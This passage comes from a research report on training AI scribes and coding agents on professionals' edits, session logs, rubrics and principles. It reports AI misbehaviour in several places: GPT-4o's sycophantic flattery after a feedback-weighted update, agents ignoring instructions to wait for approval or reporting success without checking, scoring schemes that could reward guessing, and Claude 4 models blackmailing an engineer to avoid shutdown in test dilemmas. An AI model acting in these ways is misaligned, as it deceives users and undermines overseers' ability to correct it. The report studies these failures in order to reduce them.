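Many corrections don't appear in the logs. In the observation study, some programmers fixed faults by hand instead of telling the agent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that programmers probably do this more often for small coding errors than for broken constraints, which tend to draw complaints. The real share of faulty code is therefore likely higher than 17.8%, and the shares of failures that annoy people are likely lower than the table suggests.

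SWE-chat also misses many sessions that went badly. If a programmer abandons everything the agent wrote, there is nothing to commit, so the log never enters the dataset. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would fall to 58.6.

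The programmers in both datasets volunteered to publish their sessions and worked on public projects. About 16% of the SWE-chat sessions come from Entire's own project. Programmers at a bank, working on old, poorly documented code they cannot share, might object to quite different things. *AgentLogs* (2026) needs no special logging tool because it collects hundreds of thousands of sessions from agents that run on the code-sharing site GitHub. But nearly all of these sessions come from a single product, whose users typically assign a task and wait for a finished proposal, so the logs probably contain fewer objections made during the work.

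Readers also cannot tell from the logs who was right. A programmer may blame the agent for following an instruction the programmer has forgotten giving, or may have changed goals. Tang and colleagues' model could not determine the cause of 27% of the episodes, or of about half of those involving faulty code. Researchers already use SWE-chat sessions to build simulated users for testing agents, and a simulated user trained on these logs could repeat unfair complaints along with fair ones. Telling the two apart would often require knowing the state of the project at the time, such as the files and test results the programmer was looking at, which a record of the conversation may not include.

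## Training on edits and session logs

A developer could also train an assistant directly on records of professionals' work. Researchers have tested this more with edits than with session logs. They have run into the problem that the professional often knew things that were never recorded, which also makes complaints in a log hard to judge.

### Learning what a user prefers

One approach builds up a written description of what the user likes and leaves the model unchanged. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CIPHER that does this. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short explanation of it, such as "bullet points, brief". When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds up to five similar earlier documents, merges their explanations and adds the result to the prompt.

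The researchers tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user. The simulated user's hidden preferences depended on the kind of document. For example, it preferred bullet points for encyclopedia articles and a question-and-answer format for film reviews. CIPHER reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. In a small check with seven people, the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the best competing method's in 11 of 15 pairs.

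Methods that learned one preference for all documents did worse on summaries than no learning. A single instruction to write shorter clinical notes could fail for the same reason.

Users can also read and correct a written preference. If CIPHER inferred from a specialist's legally cautious edits that she wanted every diagnosis hedged, she could delete that preference.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, changed the model itself. They point out that a developer can use the same edit in several ways:

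- train the model to imitate the final version;
- treat the draft and the final version as a preference pair, with the final version as the winner;
- count the changes, and train the model to write drafts that need fewer of them.

Their mathematical analysis suggests that imitation works well if users turn a poor draft into nearly what they want, but less well if they fix only part of it. Learning from preference pairs requires less, because the final version only has to be better than the draft. The researchers tested both methods on similar tasks with simulated users. A thorough editor applied all its hidden preferences every time, and a partial editor applied only some. The table shows how much editing new drafts needed after training, as a fraction of the draft's length.

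| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

No method was best in every case. Imitating the partial editor hardly improved the summaries, which matters because a clinician with twenty notes to sign is probably a partial editor. Misra and colleagues also tried keeping several trained models and relying more, during use, on whichever needed the least editing. This was never the best option, but it avoided the worst results.

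They did not test training on the number of changes. That number would be a crude measure of quality in a clinic, because changing "left knee" to "right knee" counts as one word, while tidying a paragraph may count as thirty. An AI scribe could also reduce the count by writing plausible text that busy clinicians don't edit.

### Edits that add what the model never saw

The simulated users in both studies edited mainly for style, and the model could in principle have met all their preferences. Clinicians also add facts, and *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a model trains on facts it had no way of knowing. Several of the researchers were working or interning at Abridge, which makes an AI scribe.

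They began with 30,000 de-identified encounters, from more than 50 specialties, in which clinicians had edited a commercial scribe's drafts. They looked at the assessment and plan section of each note. A language model split each revision into atomic edits, meaning the smallest changes that each have a single reason behind them. From these edits and earlier research, the team developed a taxonomy that asks three questions about each edit:

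- Is it clinical or non-clinical? A clinical edit changes the medical content, while a non-clinical one changes only the format or style.
- If it is clinical, is it grounded or ungrounded? The information given to the model supports a grounded edit. An ungrounded edit draws on something else, such as a conversation in the corridor.
- Is it global or personal? Most clinicians would make a global edit, while a personal edit reflects one clinician's habits.

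The researchers estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one ungrounded edit. Their automatic tagger flagged 57% of notes, and one of the researchers checked 20 notes by hand and confirmed 80% of the cases, which gives 45.6% (0.57 × 0.80). Because the hand-checked sample was small, the true figure could easily be anywhere from a third to a half, and even a third would be too many for a developer to ignore. The figure could be higher still if the tagger missed some notes.

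### One summary through the filter

Jeong and colleagues remove unsuitable edits before training. In an invented example, a model drafts a hospital discharge summary from a patient's earlier notes: "The patient was treated with antibiotics for pneumonia and improved." The clinician changes this to "Pt treated with vancomycin for pneumonia and improved. Repeat chest X-ray clear." The earlier notes mention vancomycin, but the X-ray result came in after the last note.

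| Atomic edit | Tags | Grounded filter | Grounded + Global filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "antibiotics" becomes "vancomycin" | Clinical, grounded, global | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Adds "Repeat chest X-ray clear" | Clinical, ungrounded, global | Undoes it | Undoes it |
| "The patient was" becomes "Pt" | Non-clinical, personal | Keeps it | Undoes it |

The filter undoes an edit by deleting what the clinician added, restoring what she deleted, or putting back the words she replaced. A language model then repairs any broken sentences. The training text is "Pt treated with vancomycin for pneumonia and improved" after the Grounded filter and "The patient was treated with vancomycin for pneumonia and improved" after the stricter filter.

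Without a filter, the model would train on notes with no X-ray result, paired with a summary in which the clinician correctly reports one. After enough examples like this, it could learn to end summaries with a reassuring result even when there was none.

The filter can also restore errors. Suppose the earlier notes wrongly say that the patient has diabetes, and the draft repeats this. The clinician deletes it because a specialist has just told her that the diagnosis was a mistake. Nothing in the notes supports her deletion, so the filter would probably put the diagnosis back. The model would learn to summarise its sources faithfully, including their mistakes. To fix that, the developer would have to give the model the information missing from the notes, which here is what the specialist told the clinician.

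Ungrounded edits are useful even if nobody trains on them. For example, if clinicians keep adding recent X-ray results, the developer should connect the model to the system that holds those results.

### What raw and filtered edits taught the models

Real clinical edits are confidential, so Jeong and colleagues built a dataset of simulated ones for the training experiment. They took 5,821 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, a database of patient records that approved researchers can use. Three small language models drafted a summary of each stay. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary the patient's clinician had written, first in content and then in style. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these edits and found them all reasonable.

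GPT-5.5 also tagged the edits, with uneven accuracy. It agreed with experts on whether an edit was clinical in 75% of cases. Agreement on groundedness was 78% for one model's drafts and similar for the others'. On whether an edit was global or personal, it agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits (52%). It had labelled about half of those edits global and half personal, so random guessing would have done about as well. The experts also found this question difficult, and all three reviewers agreed on only 64% of the edits.

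The researchers trained each model by imitation, with and without the filters. The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-7B. MEDCON measures how closely the medical terms in a model's summary match those in the clinician's summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. Before this comparison, they removed any facts that the earlier notes did not support from the clinicians' summaries.

| Training text | Match with clinicians' summaries (MEDCON) | Statements the earlier notes support | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
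|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.253 | 90% | 3.39 |
| Raw edits | 0.380 | 75% | 1.94 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits undone | 0.372 | 81% | 2.40 |
| All of the ungrounded edits undone | 0.371 | 88% | 3.32 |

Training on raw edits made Qwen's summaries much more like clinicians' but much less accurate. The Grounded filter kept most of the improvement and restored most of the accuracy. The intermediate steps suggest that ungrounded edits caused most of the loss in accuracy but little of the improvement, and that an imperfect tagger is still useful.

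The other two models followed a similar pattern. Training on raw edits cut Llama's accuracy score from 2.92 to 1.95, but Gemma's only from 2.32 to 2.14. With the Grounded filter, Gemma's score rose from 2.32 to 3.16.

Nurse practitioners also compared summaries of ten stays without knowing which model had written them. They judged the model trained on raw edits less faithful to the notes than the untrained model in eight of the ten. The model trained on grounded edits was at least as faithful in nine. Removing personal edits as well raised the faithfulness scores for Qwen and Llama, but their summaries matched the clinicians' less closely, so some of the edits tagged as personal were probably useful to other clinicians.

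The results depend on how good the tagger is. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the tagging and filtering instead of GPT-5.5, Qwen's accuracy score recovered only to 2.85.

The simulated edits also differ from real ones in ways that probably exaggerate the danger of training on raw edits. They nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305, whereas clinicians at Irvine mostly made drafts shorter. A deletion is much less likely than an addition to teach a model to invent facts. The simulated edits to Llama's drafts included about seven ungrounded ones per summary, while by the researchers' estimate more than half of the real notes had none. The experiment shows that raw edits can teach a model to make things up and that filtering helps, but it does not measure how much harm raw edits from a real clinic would do.

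### Reading satisfaction in programmers' messages

Session logs rarely contain a finished text for the model to imitate, so a developer first has to work out which of the assistant's replies were good. Few users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) looked instead for signs of satisfaction in what programmers typed next.

The researchers sampled 372 Google programmers who used the coding assistant in the company's own editor, and analysed about 36,000 of their messages from nine weeks in spring 2025. A language model rated the feeling in each message from extremely negative to extremely positive, and the researchers used the rating as a measure of how satisfied the programmer was with the assistant's previous reply. At first the model often misread pasted error messages as anger, so the researchers had it pick out the programmer's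 own words and rate only those.

The model rated about 7% of the messages negative and 1% positive. Programmers had clicked thumbs up or down on only 0.6% of turns, so the new method produced over 13 times as many signals. Two of the researchers labelled samples of the messages, and the model's ratings matched theirs 75% of the time. Agreement was highest for negative messages, at 85%. The researchers agreed with only 75% of the model's neutral ratings, and because it rated most messages neutral, it probably missed more positive and negative messages than it caught.

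Programmers who wrote more negative messages in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next (a correlation of 0.15), but many other things affect whether someone keeps using a tool.

Nam and colleagues suggest using the ratings to find conversations worth studying or training on, though they did not train a model. Studying them seems safer, because a person can read each conversation and work out what went wrong. The researchers acknowledge that a programmer may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with a subtly wrong one. Many corrections are also calm, like the question from the programmer who had wanted separate pages, and a search for frustration could easily miss them.

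### When users' approval misled OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, using training that gave more weight to users' approval. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

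The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its early assessment was that each change may have contributed, so the episode does not show that the clicks alone were responsible. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published days earlier, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

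Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said the new version's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later described this as "the wrong call". It promised to block future releases based on such judgments, even when the numbers look good.

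The users who gave this feedback were using ChatGPT for their own purposes, unlike paid raters, yet their feedback was still misleading. Feedback from real use is therefore not necessarily better than ratings. The useful warning came from people who had spent time with the model and noticed something they could not measure, and their way of noticing it was much closer to fieldwork.

Professionals' edits have some protection against this problem, because a clinician who signs a flattering but false note has to answer for it. But suppose a clinician suspects a migraine and the AI's draft raises a more serious possibility that she has overlooked. She may delete it, whereas she would not have edited a draft that agreed with her. An AI trained to need less editing could therefore learn to agree with whatever the clinician already thinks.

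### Replaying a session with a different agent

A developer can't find out how a programmer would have reacted to a different agent just by sending that agent the programmer's old messages. For example, if the programmer had told the original agent to undo a change it had saved too early, that message would make no sense to an agent that had waited to save.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) addresses this by building a simulated user from each recorded session. Language models read the session and list what the programmer wanted, what he would accept as success, and what led him to make each request. For example, he might have asked for a new test only after an old one failed. As the new agent works, the simulated user checks each step against this list, updates which requests still apply, and writes a reply in the programmer's style.

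The researchers tested the simulator on 89 real sessions by comparing its replies with what the programmer had actually written at the same point. Another language model scored the similarity at 53.2 out of 100, slightly above the 51.3 for the best competing simulator. When the researchers paraphrased the sessions and merged some of the messages, the two simulators did about equally well.

The last check tested whether the simulator responded sensibly to new behaviour. The team ran each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the programmer had objected to and another told to avoid them. If the simulated user reacts as the programmer would, the agent that avoids those actions should do better. That agent won 66.3% of the comparisons with this simulator and between 51% and 56% with the competing simulators, whose results could have been chance. However, in about half of the replays,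 the simulator asked for extra work that the real programmer never requested.

Kim and colleagues then used the simulator to compare five models on 58 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall, but the best model depended on how the programmer worked. GPT-6 Sol came first when all requests were predictable from the start, and fourth when some arose only from what happened along the way. A test that states the whole task at the beginning would not show this difference.

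Sixteen people also replayed their own sessions with three agents whose names were hidden. Fourteen changed their ranking of the agents, and the most common lesson was that a smaller, cheaper model would have been good enough. The participants marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

The study used the simulator to evaluate agents and did not train any. If a developer did use it for training, the scoring would need care. Each score is the share of the programmer's goals that the agent met, adjusted for how many messages the user had to send:

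score = share of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) / (simulated user's messages + 1)

The message count leaves out the opening request. Suppose an agent meets 80% of the goals, and the real programmer sent five messages. If the simulated user sends three, the score is 0.8 × 6/4 = 1.2. If it sends seven, the score falls to 0.6. A clarifying question usually adds a message, which lowers the score, so training on this score could teach the agent to guess instead. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most programmers wanted an agent to stop and check when instructions were ambiguous.

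The simulator also counts anything the programmer did not object to as accepted, though the researchers acknowledge that some programmers may have been dissatisfied without saying so.

### Patients and clients in the training data

The sixteen participants gave informed consent before providing their sessions. Kim and colleagues removed passwords and identifying details on the participants' own computers, uploaded only the parts they needed, and told participants which outside companies would process the uploaded data. Afterwards they deleted the sessions and the simulated users built from them. They warn that a detailed model of how someone works could be used to imitate that person without permission.

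This is a good procedure for programmers' own sessions, but a clinician's edits also contain information about her patients. She can agree to share her way of writing, but it is much less clear that she can agree on a patient's behalf. Jeong and colleagues describe their 30,000 encounters as de-identified and anonymised, but do not discuss whether the patients had agreed to this use. Removing names lowers the risk to patients without giving them a choice. It may also protect some people poorly, since relatives could recognise the story of why a child went into care even without a name.

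Agreeing to be recorded is different from agreeing to have the recording used to train a product. A parent may accept an AI scribe so that the social worker can listen properly, without expecting a company to study the conversation later. A council or hospital could ask for consent to training separately and make clear that refusing will not affect the person's care.

Filtering makes the privacy problem harder. The tagger needs the model's full input to decide whether an edit is grounded, and for a scribe that input is the full conversation. A developer therefore cannot protect patients' privacy by keeping only the edits. Where recordings must be deleted, as at Dumfries and Galloway Council, the filtering would have to happen before deletion. A hospital could run the filter on its own computers and release only the filtered notes, but those notes would still describe patients.

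Some offices could avoid training on their records altogether by using written preferences like those CIPHER learns. These can stay within the office, where staff can check them for client details and delete them if someone objects. Removing one person's record from a model already trained on it is much harder. But written preferences help mainly with style and emphasis, and would not make a weak model better at summarising a complicated case.

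Asking for consent also affects what a model can learn. People are probably most likely to refuse when a conversation was about abuse, addiction or a criminal charge, and most of the public defenders' work would be off limits from the start. The remaining records would therefore underrepresent the documents in which a careless phrase can do the most harm.

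## Writing professional norms into rubrics, principles and tests

A developer who has learned a norm from fieldwork can also write it down, then train or test a model on the written version. This avoids much of the privacy problem with edits and session logs. For example, the instruction "record where the patient pointed" contains no information about the patient whose sore knee prompted it. Written norms also suit developers who already steer their models with principles, rubrics and automatic checks. How well this approach works depends on how much of a profession's judgment people can put into words.

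### How much written criteria can predict

Spangher and colleagues tried to measure this in seven fields: software, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected 317 million existing judgments on 2.8 million texts. Some are verdicts by gatekeepers, such as patent examiners or software maintainers (who decide which changes a project accepts). Others are selections by experts, such as prizes for papers. The great majority are crowd reactions, such as votes on jokes, so the size of the dataset doesn't show how many professional verdicts it contains.

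The researchers built 42 prediction tasks from these judgments, such as predicting whether a maintainer merged a change. They trained three models for each task.

| Model | What it uses | Example from software |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Checks that a computer can run | Do tests that used to fail now pass? |
| Programs and written criteria | The same checks, plus a language model's scores on written criteria | Does the message explain what changed and why? |
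| Full text | The text itself, plus the scores on the criteria | Any pattern that helped predict past verdicts |

Each model has at least as much information as the one above it, so its predictions should be at least as good. The articulability gap is how much better the last model predicts than the one before it. It measures the part of shared judgment that a model can learn from examples but can't predict from written criteria.

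For example, when comparing a short story that voters in an online forum favoured with one they did not, the full-text model ranks the favoured story higher 79.2% of the time, and the model with written criteria does so 66.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the full text adds 29.2 points and the criteria add 16.5. The criteria therefore add 57% as much as the full text, which leaves a gap of 43%.

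By this measure, written criteria captured at least 85% of shared preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The gap also varied between tasks in the same field, from 8% to 28% in software and from 8% to 26% in mathematics.

A figure of 85% means that a rubric predicts 85% of what the full-text model could predict, not 85% of all verdicts. In the story example, that model was wrong about one pair in five.

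Programs alone often did much worse than written criteria. On a mathematics question site, programs that checked correctness picked the answer the questioner had accepted at most 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Written criteria, such as whether every step follows from the last, reached about 65%.

The gap could mean that the researchers missed some criteria. To check, they had language models study examples and propose standards that might explain the verdicts, and repeated this until most proposals duplicated earlier ones. They then estimated how much the undiscovered criteria would raise the score, with a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not yet caught. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 60.7% to 66.5%, and the estimated ceiling was 66.8%. A better language model as judge would have added about three points at most.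 The researchers also corrected for misleading cues, such as the time of day when someone posted a text.

That ceiling applies only to criteria this kind of search can find. The search drew on some human-written standards, including professional guidance, but language models proposed many of the criteria and applied all the written criteria. A maintainer talking about her own recent decisions might name a standard that no search of finished texts would suggest. Fieldwork could therefore narrow the gap, though nobody has tested this.

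### What a model loses by following the criteria

Two readers compared texts that scored much higher under the full-text model than under the criteria with texts that scored about the same under both. The texts with much lower criteria scores tended to be clearly written, contain a twist or be new in some way. The readers could name these qualities but often struggled to describe them further. Most people would have the same trouble writing a rubric item for "novel."

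Criteria also tended to capture less of what could be predicted when more people took part in a judgment. In academic research, they captured 64% of what could be predicted about prizes, 61% about acceptance and 58% about citations. This is mildly encouraging for workplaces, where a single partner or maintainer often decides.

A gap matters if it changes which text a model picks. Spangher and colleagues tested this on sets of texts from which people had already chosen. The full-text model's top pick matched people's choice more often than the other model's in 13 of 16 tasks. For accepted papers, its success rate was about 11 percentage points higher. When the two models picked different papers to accept, the full-text model's pick matched the reviewers' choice about twice as often as the other model's.

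In a second experiment, both models ranked 18 AI answers and a smaller number of human ones for each prompt. The full-text model's top choice ranked at about the 70th percentile with the model that used written criteria, whose own top choice ranked at only about the 60th percentile with the full-text model. Texts chosen for their unwritten qualities usually met the criteria fairly well, but choosing by the criteria more often produced a text without those qualities. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria favoured a scene full of dialogue and rising tension, while the full-text model favoured a quiet first-person account with a distinctive voice.

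The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The comparison is plausible, but the difference between the 60th and 70th percentiles is modest. Nobody had judged these AI answers, so both rankings could be wrong. The researchers also did not train a model on either ranking, so it is still unknown how much training on a rubric would remove quality that the rubric doesn't describe.

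The researchers do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. They call what they found a gap because they ruled out several other explanations for it. Their legal data covers patent decisions, public comments on proposed regulations and votes on a legal question site, which have little to do with clients. The high figure for law therefore does not show that anyone could write down how a public defender advises a frightened client on a plea. The dataset contains no clinical notes or social work records.

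### Rubrics written by experts

Developers already pay professionals to write criteria. For HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. A language model applies the criteria, each of which adds or subtracts up to 10 points. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, covers 44 occupations and relies less on written criteria. Professionals supply tasks based on their own work, and others in the same occupation compare an AI's finished document with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The graders can therefore apply standards that nobody has written down. However, every new round of grading needs experts, and those experts do not have to use the document afterwards.

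Cognition, the company behind the Windsurf comparisons, took the written approach much further in software. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

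In one task, this process brought out an unwritten norm. A project printed warnings from many places in its code, and the agent had to write a single function for printing them and use it everywhere. Some warnings ran over several lines. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same warning, but the maintainer had made it a blocker for any line to bypass the function. If someone later changed where the function sends its output, Claude's version would split the message in two. The task description did not mention this requirement, and the maintainer might never have stated it without having to write a rubric.

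Lu and colleagues also had the maintainers test their own criteria. Each maintainer played a lazy programmer and tried to pass with a bad solution, then wrote a valid but unusual solution to check that it would pass. Each also had to write four solutions whose scores ranged from 0 to 100%. These steps address two common faults in rubrics: criteria that a model can satisfy without doing the job, and criteria tied too closely to the maintainer's own solution.

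Automatic tests and a language model, rather than the maintainers, grade the agents using the maintainers' criteria. Lu and colleagues write that a maintainer would approve any change that met the standards, but they report no trial in which maintainers judged the passing solutions themselves. The score is therefore a careful prediction of what a maintainer would do.

### FrontierCode 2.0

The second version, which Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced in October, puts more weight on constraints that users leave unstated, such as reusing the project's existing code, following its conventions and writing tests that would catch a bug. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers than the first. The table shows some of the scores at launch.

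| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Cognition has an interest in these results because SWE-2 is its own model. SWE-2's score more than halved on the new version, but the gains from Cognition's training seem to have carried over, which is some evidence against the model having been trained to suit the old version. According to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), the company built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The larger tasks in version 2.0 may favour the strongest models.

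Some criteria conflict. A "thoroughness" criterion may require an agent asked to fix a bug in one place to fix it in a similar place nearby, while a "scope" criterion penalises changes to code that the task did not involve. Programmers in the logs and surveys often complained that agents did more than they had asked for, so a general instruction to be thorough could easily make agents worse. The maintainers avoid this by deciding separately for each task which changes beyond the request the agent should make, which is one reason the rubrics take so long to write. An agent at work has no such rubric and has to judge this for itself.

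FrontierCode also misses much of what programmers object to. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the agent works alone in an isolated copy of the project. The rubric then applies to the finished change. An agent that ignored an instruction to wait for approval, or reported success without checking, could still get full marks. Broken constraints and inaccurate reports were among the three most common kinds of failure in the session logs.

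### When experts have less time

Most teams cannot devote 40 hours of expert work to each task. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, studied a more typical project, a chatbot that advises university teachers. One of the researchers joined the three-person development team for 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 and observed about 71 hours of its work. The researcher also interviewed the developers and the teaching consultants who helped them.

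The developers first wanted to record real consultations between the consultants and teachers, but gave up the idea because recording might discourage teachers from coming and damage the trust the service depended on. They then staged some consultations, but the transcripts were too few and too messy. So they built a chatbot that played a teacher asking for help, and 18 experts typed replies to it, producing more than 130 conversations. That was still too few for training, so the team used AI to expand them to 1,000. Nobody checked the synthetic conversations directly before the team trained on them.

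Each change was reasonable, but together they made the training material very different from real consultations. The simulated teacher had no job to lose, while a real teacher who fears for her job might mention that fear only after some minutes with someone she trusts.

The developers took their first criteria from online advice about good practice and recognised that these were too generic. To improve them, they held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts. The workshops used nine hours of expert time, compared with more than 6,000 for the first FrontierCode.

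The experts found the workshops hard. They had to judge whether the criteria would make a language model score the chatbot properly, but they kept judging the chatbot instead. One said it took a while "to figure out what we were actually doing". They also could not see right away how changing a criterion affected the scores, so most of their edits were small. A tool that showed the effect of each edit would have let them test the criteria more as the maintainers did when they tried to break their own rubrics.

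The team asked experts to score whole conversations against the finished criteria, but the work proved too tedious, so the developers took it over, feeling they had learned how the experts would judge. They also considered setting aside any criterion on which most answers scored perfectly. This makes sense for comparing two models, but it could remove the only check on something essential. For example, if every current model keeps what a teacher tells it confidential, a criterion about confidentiality won't distinguish between them, but the next model might fail it.

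Experts grew tired of the simulated teacher too, because its problems repeated. One could manage only two or three conversations at a time and began picking the more unusual ones to stay interested, which probably made the data less typical of ordinary consultations. The same expert was uneasy about "giving it all my tips and tricks" when the chatbot might take over part of the job. Others were willing to help because colleagues at their own university ran the project, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. Commercial developers may therefore find the most thoughtful experts the hardest to recruit. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts exactly how a team will use their knowledge and considering authorship or shared rights as well as hourly pay.

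### Starting from what went wrong

A criterion is easier to write when the expert has a recent failure in mind. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) asked 12 researchers from several disciplines to keep a "misalignment diary" for two weeks. Whenever an AI assistant's response did not fit the situation, the participants noted what they had wanted, what they got, what they tried next and how it ended. They then discussed in four workshops why the failures mattered.

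Some entries described plain errors, such as invented sources, while others depended on a discipline's standards. One participant asked broadly for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another, a researcher, asked how to protect distressed people taking part in a mental health study. The assistant suggested that leaving out people in crisis would make the study less true to lived experience. The researcher saw this suggestion as ethically dangerous, though it may sound principled to someone outside the field.

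Diaries like these cost little and could be a good basis for rubrics. The slavery example could become the criterion "an answer to a broad historical question covers more than one country, or states which one it covers". The discussion afterwards adds the reason, which the diary entry may not contain.

Arzberger and colleagues would be wary of this use. They argue that values depend on the situation, so developers cannot settle them in advance and must let users shape a system's behaviour as they use it. Their participants imagined tools for this, including a map showing which parts of the world an answer drew on and sliders for trading one value against another. Several also thought it proper to respond to a conflict of values by not using the assistant, a choice that a rubric for scoring answers cannot capture. Social workers sometimes make a similar choice when they leave the recorder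 off.

Their objection is strongest where practitioners disagree, as social workers do about how to write records. It is weaker as an argument against writing down any norms at all, because an assistant needs some default behaviour before its user adjusts a slider, and several participants did not want to learn how to steer an assistant. The 12 participants came from the researchers' own networks, and nobody built or tested the tools they imagined.

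### Training on reasons

Rubrics score particular outputs, whereas a principle is meant to guide a model in situations that the principle's writers did not foresee. Anthropic has published one of the more detailed experiments on whether principles do this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent that learned of a plan to shut it down could blackmail the engineer responsible.

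They concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of the relevant safety data was ordinary chat, without any examples of an agent using tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chatting. This supports a central worry that ratings may not prepare a model for kinds of work the raters never saw.

The obvious remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on dilemmas like those in the test. The researchers generated about 10,000 in which the AI behaved well, but training on them reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even less well, apparently because its scores were a poor measure of behaviour in this setting.

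Next they used responses in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The actions in these responses were much the same as before, so the explanations seem to have caused most of the drop.

The most data-efficient training used conversations quite unlike the test. A person faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave advice guided by Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should act and why. These conversations worked as well as the largest set of test-like cases while using one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. When the researchers skipped the final step of rewriting each answer after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

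They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later training.

The comparison between the examples with and without reasons is the most useful one for professional norms. A signed clinical note resembles an example without reasons. If the result also holds for professional norms, a developer should pair edits with explanations from interviews, such as the surgeon's remark that an insurer will want to see how many weeks of physical therapy the patient has tried.

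But it may not carry over to local professional conventions. Claude presumably already knew from its training text that blackmail is wrong, and needed to apply this when acting as an agent. It may know nothing about how a particular family court reads the phrase "mother claims". Explaining a principle can help a model use knowledge it has, but someone has to supply new information such as a local convention. Kutasov and colleagues did not study norms of this kind, and they ran most of their experiments on two older and smaller types of Claude model.

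Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a more recent article from the same company. He writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The article sets out plans for his team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, so this is a general judgment rather than the result of one experiment.

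The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training could fail to carry over. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations. Training with reasons and varied material helped on the tests they ran, but this doesn't show that principles reliably carry over. So a developer who uses only children's records to train a scribe on a principle about respectful language should check what the scribe writes about an adult with dementia.

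### One norm written three ways

One example is the small norm behind the programmer's remark, "Well, that's not nice," when an agent changed the file he was editing. A developer could write it down in any of these forms, all invented for illustration.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Rubric item | The agent does not change a file that the user is editing, unless the user asked it to change that file. |
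| Principle | People lose track of their own work when someone else changes it while they are busy with it. Check with them before touching anything they are in the middle of. |
| Test scenario | A simulated user is halfway through editing a file. The simplest solution to the task would change that file. The agent passes if it asks first or finds a way around the file. |

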